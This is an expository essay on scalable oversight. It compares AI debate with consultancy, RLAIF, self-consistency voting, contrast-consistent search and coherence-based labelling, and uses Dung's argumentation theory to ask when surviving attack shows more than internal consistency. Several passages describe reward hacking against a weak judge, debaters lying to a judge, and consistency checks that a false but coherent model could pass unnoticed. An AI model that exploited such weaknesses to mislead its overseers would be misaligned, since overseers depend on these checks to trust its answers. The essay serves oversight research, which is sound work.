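# What AI debate tells an overseer beyond internal consistency

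## What are debate, consistency and defence against attack?

Scalable oversight is the set of methods a weaker overseer uses to supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer may be a person, or a smaller, older model that stands in for one. During training, a person or another model grades the system's answers, and the system is shifted towards answers that earn high grades. Developers need scalable oversight because a grader who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will reward the wrong things.

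*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are progressively harder for a person to grade. The first are tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. The next are tasks that a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a backflip by a robot with unfamiliar controls. The hardest are tasks where a person can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. A second system could point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be hard to judge, and may have its own flaws that somebody would have to point out, and so on. The paper proposes turning this regress into a game between two AI systems, called debate.

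### The 2018 proposal

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

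The judge needs an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates mainly provide a training signal. Once training is over, a developer can stop the game after the opening answers and use those, on the theory that agents trained this way will open with an answer they could have defended.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which tips the judge towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to decide at any of these three points, but would have lacked relevant information at the first two. The debate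 therefore ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

The exchange leaves out most of what bears on the question. Nobody compares the beaches, or mentions that it is February. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion with "Hawaii", the judge should have given the win to Bob, since Alice would have abandoned Alaska. A debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, and the line is informative about the tree only if both agents choose their moves well. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a strong player's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the score is evidence about the opening. (They also prove a result in complexity theory about how much a limited judge could decide if both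 agents played perfectly.)

The proposal depends on a conjecture, which is the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper says that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, the further hopes are that each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that ordinary training methods can find that strategy, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as unrestricted AI. The rules guarantee none of this, because they reward the agent that convinces the judge. Honesty is a winning strategy only to the extent that the opponent can expose a lie in a way the judge understands.

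### Consultancy, AI feedback and discussion without a judge

Experimenters can find out what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues one answer to the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses consultancy to simulate reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply the reward.

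In the original version of consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to argue for, and the assigned answer is correct half of the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). A judge who always believes the consultant is then right in 50% of cases. This comparison is arguably too easy for debate to beat, because it makes a model defend answers it would not have given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, in which the model works out its own answer and argues for it, still without a critic.

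A second comparison is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a model scores another model's outputs against stated principles and the scores serve as the reward. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the company Anthropic, is an early example. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites it as evidence that written principles can replace continuous human judgment. RLAIF is inexpensive and applies to almost any task. Its known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit its judge's errors, so its scores rise while its answers get worse.

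Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two set-ups in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In their RLAIF baseline, a model solves a mathematics problem, and a weaker judge, which the researchers never update, votes eight times on whether the solution wins. The model's reward is the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic and writes an objection that the judge reads before voting. If the solver gets six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge's verdicts tracked correctness for longer with a critic than without one. The game has the same incentives as the 2018 one, with the small difference that the critic argues that the solver's answer is wrong instead of defending a rival answer.

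Elasky and colleagues treat these arrangements as a series of steps. In the first, which is close to plain RLAIF, the judge sees a problem and a proposed answer. In the second, the judge also sees the answer's author defend it. The third is debate, which adds a critic who has a reason to find something wrong. Each step gives the judge more text, but only debate adds a source that does not share the author's interest in having the answer accepted.

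The literature also uses "debate" for a different procedure, better called multi-agent discussion. Several models exchange answers and revise them, often taking a majority vote at the end, with no separate judge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested this procedure on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Discussion raised unanimity by 37 points on questions about moral trade-offs, but it was more accurate than a simple vote only in disciplinary reasoning. Agents in such a discussion may agree on an error, whereas debaters before a judge have no incentive to agree, so little can be inferred about one procedure from results on the other.

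### Dung's theory of attack and defence

A debate leaves behind a transcript of claims, objections and replies. Formal argumentation theory offers precise ways to determine which claims have survived, and most of these methods go back to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The theory starts with an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, stress that the theory selects arguments by the shape of this graph alone, regardless of what the arguments are about.

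Suppose that a developer wants to release a new model, and that two debaters dispute whether it is safe. Three arguments come up:

- *a*: The model is safe, because it passed its evaluation.
- *b*: The test questions leaked into the training data.
- *c*: The logs show that the developer held the test set out of training.

Argument *b* attacks *a* because a model that has already seen the questions can pass without being safe. Argument *c* attacks *b*, and there are no other attacks, so the graph is a chain, *c* → *b* → *a*. Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, calls this pattern simple reinstatement. Here *b* rules out *a*, and *c* restores *a* by ruling out *b*.

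A set of arguments is consistent, or conflict-free, if no argument in it attacks itself or another member of the set. The three arguments *a*, *b* and *c* can form eight sets, and five of these are conflict-free: the empty set, {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*}. The other three each contain *b* and an argument that it attacks or that attacks it.

Requiring a set to be conflict-free rules out very little. Both {*b*} and {*a*, *c*} are conflict-free, adding another argument to either would make it inconsistent, and they imply opposite answers about whether the evaluation shows anything. Young objects that {*b*} should not count as a winning position, since *c* defeats *b* and nothing defeats *c*. Baroni and colleagues explain that the test fails here because it ignores the direction of the attacks. If *a* attacked *b* and *b* attacked *c*, the same five sets would pass.

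Direction comes in with the notion of defence. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. An argument that nobody attacks needs no help, so every set defends it, even the empty one. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Applied to the five conflict-free sets, this gives:

| Conflict-free set | Arguments it defends | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
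| empty set | *c* | Yes; it has no members to defend |
| {*a*} | *c* | No; *b* attacks *a*, and the set has no reply to *b* |
| {*b*} | *c* | No; *c* attacks *b*, and the set has no reply to *c* |
| {*c*} | *a*, *c* | Yes; nothing attacks *c* |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a*, *c* | Yes; *c* attacks the only attacker of *a* |

The empty set, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*} remain. The set {*a*} is consistent, since its only argument does not attack itself, but it is ruled out because a debater who asserts only *a* cannot answer the charge of a leak. Adding *c* gives *a* a defence. An argument is defensible if it belongs to at least one admissible set, so *a* is defensible here, as a member of {*a*, *c*}, and *b* is not.

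Admissibility alone does not settle which set of arguments to accept, because even the empty set is admissible, and a judge who accepts nothing has not decided anything. An acceptance rule, called a semantics in the technical literature, determines which sets to accept. These sets are called extensions. Dung's rules are easiest to state with a function *F*, where *F*(*S*) is the set of all arguments that *S* defends. A conflict-free set *S* is admissible if *F*(*S*) contains all of *S*.

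A complete extension is a conflict-free set *S* with *F*(*S*) = *S*, so it contains every argument it defends and no others. Dung describes this as the position of a confident agent who believes everything he can defend. Only {*a*, *c*} is complete here. The empty set defends *c* but does not contain it, and {*c*} defends *a* but does not contain it.

The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and so the most cautious. In a finite framework, one can build it by applying *F* repeatedly, starting from the empty set. The first step admits the unattacked arguments, each later step adds the arguments defended by those already admitted, and the process stops when a step adds nothing. In the example, *F*(∅) = {*c*} and *F*({*c*}) = {*a*, *c*}. A further step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}.

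A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. This rule suits a judge who wants to accept as much as can reasonably stand together. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so no argument is left undecided. In the example, {*a*, *c*} is again the only set that qualifies under either rule, since the only argument outside it is *b*, which *c* attacks.

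All the rules give the same result here, and Dung proved that they must do so whenever the framework contains no endless chain of attacks. They can give different results when arguments attack each other in a circle. For example, if the only two arguments attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, while each argument by itself is a preferred extension. Researchers still use these definitions, for instance in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026).

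These sets are also directly linked to a contest between two sides. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) represents this contest with dispute trees. A proponent puts forward an argument, the opponent replies with an attacker, and the proponent attacks that attacker. The tree branches wherever a player has more than one possible reply. The argument belongs to the grounded extension if the proponent has a strategy that answers every move by the opponent and brings every line of play to an end. Here the proponent plays *a*, the opponent can only play *b*, the proponent plays *c*, and the opponent has no moves left.

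A debate of the 2018 kind shows the judge less than this. The winning strategy has to cover every attack the opponent could have made, but the transcript records only the one the opponent did make. This makes no difference when there is only a single chain of three arguments, but when there are a thousand possible objections to *a*, it matters a great deal whether the opponent picked the best one.

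### Consistent, defensible and true

A set's consistency depends only on relations inside the set, while its ability to defend its members depends on what others have argued against them. Dung describes this as a contrast between "internal" and "external" stability of beliefs, and likens the two to sides of the same coin. In a live debate, a set's ability to defend its members can change with every turn. After the first statement, the framework contains only *a*, which stands unopposed. After the second, *b* stands and *a* falls, although *a* is as consistent as before. After the third, *a* stands again.

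An accepted argument can still be false. Suppose *c* is false because the developer's logs cover only the files that its own staff collected, and a copy of the test questions entered the training data through a public web page. Then *b* is correct, and passing the evaluation shows much less than is claimed in *a*. But nobody has attacked *c*, so the graph does not change and {*a*, *c*} remains the grounded, preferred and stable extension. In Young's terms, the claim of an unattacked argument counts as provisionally true until someone explicitly rebuts it. If the opponent had mentioned the web page, *c* and *a* would have been rejected and *b* accepted, but no acceptance rule can supply an objection that nobody raised.

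An argument can also lose to a false attack. If the proponent never thinks to check the logs, *a* loses to *b* even if no questions leaked. The attack from *b* targets only the step from the test result to safety, so the model could be safe even if the questions did leak. In that case, *a* would reach a true conclusion through a worthless argument.

So surviving attack is evidence that a claim is true only if we also assume something about the attackers. Irving and colleagues' conjecture that refuting a lie is easier than telling one would supply that assumption. If they are right, an opponent rewarded for winning should find any flaw in *c* and tell the judge, so its silence about *c* would be a reason to believe *c*. But if the opponent does not know about the web page, or cannot make the judge see why it matters, its silence means little. The judge reads the same three statements in either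 case. The question is whether, and under what conditions, the judge can learn anything about a claim's truth from the outcome of a debate that a check for internal consistency would not reveal.

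## How much can an overseer learn from consistency alone?

An overseer who has answers from only one model can still check whether they are consistent with one another. The overseer can do this without knowing the right answers, which makes the check attractive for supervising a model that knows more than its overseer. Researchers have checked the consistency of a model's answers to related questions, its repeated answers to one question, the numbers it computes internally, and the labels it gives to a whole dataset.

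### Logical checks across related answers

The answers to some questions constrain each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses two such constraints: two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. A program can count the pairs of a model's answers that break these rules.

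Each broken rule proves that at least one answer in the pair is wrong. The overseer learns this without reading either response, but does not learn which answer to reject. A check that compares only pairs of answers also misses some errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example that amounts to three statements about height: Jane is taller than Martha, Karen is shorter than Martha, and Jane is shorter than Karen. At least one is false, yet any two can be true together. In a Dung framework, where each attack runs from one argument to another, the three statements would form a conflict-free set unless someone combined two of them into a single argument against the third.

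Passing a consistency check doesn't show that a model's answers are true. Suppose an overseer asks a model ten yes-no questions and the negation of each. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer all twenty. The model passes if it answers every negation with the opposite of its answer to the original question, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pass. Only one of these gets every question right, and another gets every question wrong, so a model that always asserted the opposite of the truth would pass.

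Coherentists, the philosophers who hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, face the same problem. Coherence in their sense requires more than consistency, since the members of a coherent set also make each other more probable. For example, the claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to anything outside the set. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system has rivals that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience,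 which in effect lets in some information from outside.

### Witnesses who agree

Agreement can still be strong evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because witnesses telling false stories would rarely choose the same one out of so many.

The effect is easy to calculate. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* supplies a setting with ten suspects, one of whom is Smith, and an initial probability of 0.1 that Smith committed the crime. Assume that each witness names Smith with probability 0.8 if Smith is guilty and 0.2 if Smith is innocent. The ratio of the second number to the first, *x* = 0.25, measures how unreliable a witness is. A perfect witness has *x* = 0, and a worthless one, who is as likely to name Smith either way, has *x* = 1. A formula from Bovens and Hartmann (2006),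 in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, then gives the probability of guilt after *n* independent witnesses have named Smith, where *h* is the initial probability:

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*x*ⁿ)

With one witness, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.31. A second witness raises it to 0.64 and a third to 0.88.

Now suppose that the second and third witnesses saw nothing and only repeat the first. They would name Smith whether or not Smith was guilty, so their reports add nothing and the probability stays at 0.31. In an intermediate case, each later witness has an even chance of copying the first and otherwise reports independently. A later witness then names Smith with probability 0.9 if Smith is guilty and 0.6 if Smith is innocent, so the probability of guilt rises slowly as more witnesses name Smith.

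| Witnesses naming Smith | All independent | Later ones copy half the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In each of the three situations in the bottom row, a court would hear the same testimony, with all three witnesses naming Smith and none contradicting another. The difference between 0.31 and 0.88 comes entirely from how the witnesses arrived at their statements, which the court can't learn by checking those statements for consistency.

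Independent witnesses don't help if their individual reports have no credibility. With *x* = 1, the formula gives 0.1 for any number of witnesses. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could justify a belief even if no single report had any credibility. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is impossible under the usual definitions of independence and credibility. Michael Huemer, who had made an early version of Olsson's argument, has since proposed other definitions under which BonJour's claim is possible but not proven.

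One might hope that with independent and partly reliable sources, a more coherent set of claims would at least always be the more probable one, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann proved that this fails too. They compare two sets of three claims, and in each set the initial probability that all three are true is 5%. The sets differ in how the remaining probability is spread:

| | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All three false |
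|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Second set | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Three independent sources now report the three claims. If the sources are good (*x* = 0.1), the second set is more probable, at 65% against 61%. If they are mediocre (*x* = 0.5), the first set is more probable, at 17% against 15%. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so its ranking cannot match the order of probability in both. Olsson found a similar result for two witnesses who agree completely.

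These proofs rule out a universal rule, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable, for almost every measure of coherence philosophers have proposed. It also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. How much an overseer should trust coherence therefore depends on the sources, and when the sources are all the same model, their independence is the condition most in doubt.

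### Majority vote over repeated answers

Self-consistency is the best-known way to use agreement among a language model's answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its reasoning, and the most common final answer becomes the output. Wang and colleagues introduced the method and reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

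Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested voting on two small recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model answered 300 questions that require combining several facts, and did so three times per question. The results show how accuracy varied with agreement:

| Three answers | Llama: questions | Llama: vote correct | Ministral: questions | Ministral: vote correct |
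|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 98 | 74% |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 109 | 52% |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 93 | 19% |

When all three answers differed, the chosen one was wrong more than 80% of the time, so disagreement was a good warning sign. Unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was right, especially for Llama, whose unanimous answers were wrong about half the time.

Llama's three answers to each question were not independent. It was right on about 40% of the questions. If each answer had had a 40% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, all three would have been right on about 19 of the 300. They were all right on about 66 and all wrong on about 61. A question that is hard for a model on the first attempt is usually hard on the second, and a misconception from training affects every attempt. Taking more samples gives a better estimate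 of which answer the model gives most often, but it does not test that answer against anything else.

Voting therefore gained little in this experiment. It beat a single answer by less than one point on the multi-fact questions for both models. On GSM8K it gained two points for Llama and lost 16 for Ministral, a loss that Hu and colleagues put down to too much randomness in the sampling. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but an overseer needs help mainly with questions at the edge of a model's ability, where shared errors are most likely. (Whether models do better by discussing their answers than by voting is a separate question.)

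Disagreement within a single answer can also be a warning sign. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) read a true-or-false verdict from each layer of a model as it processed a statement. Strong disagreement among the middle layers was the best predictor that the model's final verdict would be wrong.

### Contrast-consistent search

A model may also output something false although its internal computations contain the right answer, for instance because it is imitating a text full of mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for consistency in the hidden states, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

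1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the ending itself no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability that the statement is true.

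The training uses no correct answers. If *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ its output for the "No" statement, training minimises the average over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe for always giving 0.5, which would also make the first term zero. The formula treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, so it doesn't show which of the two groups of statements is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one.

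Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. A misleading prompt containing a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-no property of the questions has the same consistency as truth. Burns and colleagues had argued that the method finds truth because few other features of a model would have this consistency. An arbitrary example is whether a question contains the letter *z*. Suppose the probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that contain a *z*, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for the rest. The two outputs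 always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the formula gives zero, the best possible score.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. It shows that any probe can be changed to reproduce any sorting of the questions into two groups, without changing its score. The change replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with the sorting. The score stays the same under a slightly corrected formula that treats high and low probabilities alike. So the training objective cannot distinguish truth from any other way of sorting the questions. The theorems do not establish that a simple probe can express every such sorting, or that training would find it, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

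The first experiment used film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", which they did perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character named Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted that opinion. A third experiment left the opinion implicit. In its prompt, Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while doing well on other topics.

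Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second experiment, which is that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Even then, it would not be detecting the truth about the review. They also found that contrast-consistent search made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The consistency condition therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results.

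Burns anticipated part of this objection in 2022, arguing that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people are useful to a model trained to predict internet text. This is a concrete case of the alternative systems objection, because each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own.

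### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues, including Burns, responded by requiring more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. To score a set, the algorithm hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model assigns to it given all the other labelled examples, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. It then multiplies the sum by a constant and subtracts the number of logical contradictions.

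The search typically begins with eight random labels. The algorithm then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

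The results were much better than those of contrast-consistent search. In judging GSM8K solutions, a model trained on its own labels reached 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The method also reached about 80% accuracy at guessing the gender of a blog's author, against 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched a version trained with human labels.

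The logical checks contributed only part of this result. On TruthfulQA, removing the contradiction count made the results only moderately worse. On a task of comparing two responses for helpfulness, removing it almost always led the search to give every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The logical checks mostly prevented this collapse, and the useful information came from what the model had learned in pretraining.

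Another test shows that the algorithm depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, then had the algorithm label which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing. Labeling poems by whether they mention the sun would be perfectly consistent, but nothing the model had learned about good poems would lead the algorithm to do so. That failure is unavoidable for this task, but it raises the question of what happens when something else is more prominent in the model than truth.

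*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests contrast-consistent search and several related methods on Llama models. One of these is a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. On mathematics problems, accuracy typically fell by more than ten points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. When the task was to judge whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

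The methods also did poorly under two other conditions. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were harmless, no method that relied on that set separated malicious commands from harmless ones well. On a set that mixed mathematics with political value judgements, the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that an overseer would not notice such failures in real use, because an overseer who turns to these methods has no correct answers to compare the labels with.

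*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the methods work when they do. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to them. In the paper's example, a model guesses which sauces a person uses for a burger and fries. Mustard is the likeliest sauce for the burger, at 35%, with mayonnaise at 30%. But people who put mayonnaise on burgers also dip their fries in it, so mayonnaise for both has a joint probability of 30%, while mustard on the burger and ketchup for the fries has only 17.5%. Considering the answers together therefore changes the best guess for the burger from mustard to mayonnaise.

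Making a model's answers more consistent improves them only if the model is right about which answers go together. Qiu and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the pretrained model's expectations are close to the process that generates the correct answers. The guarantee also assumes that some correct labels are available, and its extension to the case with no correct labels rests on a conjecture. If a model's expectations about a topic are systematically wrong, its most coherent set of answers may well be wrong too.

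Qiu and colleagues also prove that a procedure they call debate is an exact instance of optimising coherence. In this procedure, one model writes arguments for and against a claim and repeatedly revises each in light of the other. There is no judge, and neither side gains anything by exposing an error. The theorem therefore does not cover the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the opponent is rewarded for attacking a false claim even if the claim is fully consistent with the model's other beliefs. That game might still tell an overseer more than whether those beliefs are coherent.

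## When does surviving attack say more than being consistent?

In the dispute over leaked test questions, the defence requirement ruled out two of the five conflict-free sets, {*a*} and {*b*}, because the attacks in the chain *c* → *b* → *a* all run one way. If every argument also attacked its attackers, the requirement would rule out no conflict-free sets.

### Attacks that go both ways

An argumentation framework is symmetric if *y* attacks *x* whenever *x* attacks *y*. Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis (2005), in *Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, studied finite frameworks of this kind in which no argument attacks itself. In such a framework every conflict-free set is admissible, and the proof takes three lines:

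1. Take any conflict-free set *S*, and suppose that an argument *y* attacks some member *x* of *S*.
2. By symmetry, *x* attacks *y*.
3. So *S* attacks every attacker of its members, which is all that a conflict-free set needs to be admissible.

Young also proves the converse. If *y* attacks *x* and *x* attacks neither *y* nor itself, then {*x*} is conflict-free but doesn't defend *x* against *y*. So in a framework without self-attacks, requiring defence rules out at least one conflict-free set exactly when at least one attack is not mutual.

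Suppose that the judge in the running example records only which arguments clash, and draws each clash as an attack in both directions. All five conflict-free sets then become admissible:

| Conflict-free set | Admissible in the chain? | Admissible if every attack goes both ways? |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | Yes | Yes; it has no members to defend |
| {*a*} | No | Yes; *a* attacks *b* |
| {*b*} | No | Yes; *b* attacks both *a* and *c* |
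| {*c*} | Yes | Yes; *c* attacks *b* |
| {*a*, *c*} | Yes | Yes; *a* and *c* both attack *b* |

The largest admissible sets are now {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, the same two opposed positions that the consistency check left standing.

In a symmetric framework without self-attacks, every single argument is also defensible, however bad it is, because {*x*} is conflict-free for every argument *x*. An argument belongs to all the preferred extensions only if no other argument attacks it. This fits Coste-Marquis and colleagues' finding that symmetric frameworks allow only two distinct forms of acceptability. A judge can learn from such a debate which claims somebody disputed, but not which side had the better arguments.

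### One-way attacks may not be enough

The most natural reading of the running example lies between the chain and the symmetric version. The test questions cannot have leaked if the developer really held them out, so arguments *b* and *c* contradict and attack each other. But *a* does not attack *b*, because a good test score is not evidence against a leak.

The attack from *b* to *a* still goes one way, and {*a*} is still not admissible. But the maximal conflict-free sets, {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, are both admissible. A judge who wants to accept a maximal conflict-free set therefore has the same two options whether or not the set must defend its members against attack.

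Elaroussi, Nourine and colleagues (2023), in *On the preferred extensions of argumentation frameworks*, worked out exactly when this happens, that is, when the preferred extensions are the same as the largest conflict-free sets. For frameworks without self-attacks, their theorem comes to the following. Defence rules out one of the largest conflict-free sets if and only if there are two arguments *x* and *y* such that

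- *y* attacks *x*, and *x* does not attack *y*; and
- some conflict-free set contains *x* and clashes with every argument that attacks *y*.

The second condition describes someone who holds *x* but has rejected everything that could have answered *y*. In the original chain, *c* attacks *b* and nothing attacks *c*, so the condition holds trivially for {*b*}. If *b* and *c* attack each other instead, the only one-way attack is from *b* to *a*. Only *c* answers *b*, and the only argument that conflicts with *c* is *b*, which cannot be held together with *a*. The condition therefore fails, and defence removes neither of the largest sets.

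This changes if we add an argument *d*, the claim that the developer kept no logs, so that *c* and *d* attack each other. The largest conflict-free sets are now {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*a*, *d*}. Somebody who accepts {*a*, *d*} says the evaluation shows the model is safe but denies that the only evidence against a leak exists. This position is consistent, but it contains no reply to *b*, so defence rules it out. Defence does not help the judge choose between the other two sets.

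It is hard in general to tell whether a framework contains such a pair of arguments. Elaroussi and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so a method that was fast on every framework would show that P = NP. They also give a fast method for frameworks in which no argument has more than a few attackers. An overseer facing a large dispute may therefore have no fast way to tell whether hearing the attacks will eliminate anything.

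### Arguments built from classical logic

So far the arrows have been a matter of judgement. In logic-based argumentation, they follow from the content of the arguments. The best-known result in this area is Cayrol's from 1995, which Vesic (2014), in *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, sets out and extends. It uses three definitions:

- The premises are a finite set of statements in propositional logic, and may contradict one another.
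- An argument consists of some premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Its premises must be consistent, and the conclusion must not follow from any smaller selection of them.
- One argument attacks another by direct undercut if its conclusion is equivalent to the negation of one of the other's premises.

For example, let *p* be "The model passed its evaluation" and *q* be "The model is safe", and take the three premises *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". Any two of these premises can be true together, but not all three. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of premises that would become inconsistent if any of the remaining premises were added. Each pair of premises here is a maximal consistent subset, so there are three.

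Cayrol proved that the stable extensions correspond one to one to the maximal consistent subsets. Each extension contains exactly the arguments that one can build from its subset. Vesic showed that the same holds for preferred extensions.

One half of the proof shows that the arguments using only premises from a maximal consistent subset *M* form a stable extension. None of these arguments attacks another, because *M* would then imply the negation of one of its own members. Any other argument uses some premise *s* that is not in *M*. Since *M* is maximal, adding *s* would create a contradiction, so *M* implies "not *s*". The extension therefore contains an argument for "not *s*", which attacks the outside argument. The other half shows that the premises behind a stable extension never contradict one another.

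Direct undercut produces many one-way attacks. In the example, the argument from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q* attacks the bare assertion of "not *q*". The bare assertion does not attack back, because it negates neither premise. Even so, a consistency check on the premises would have shown everything the extensions contain.

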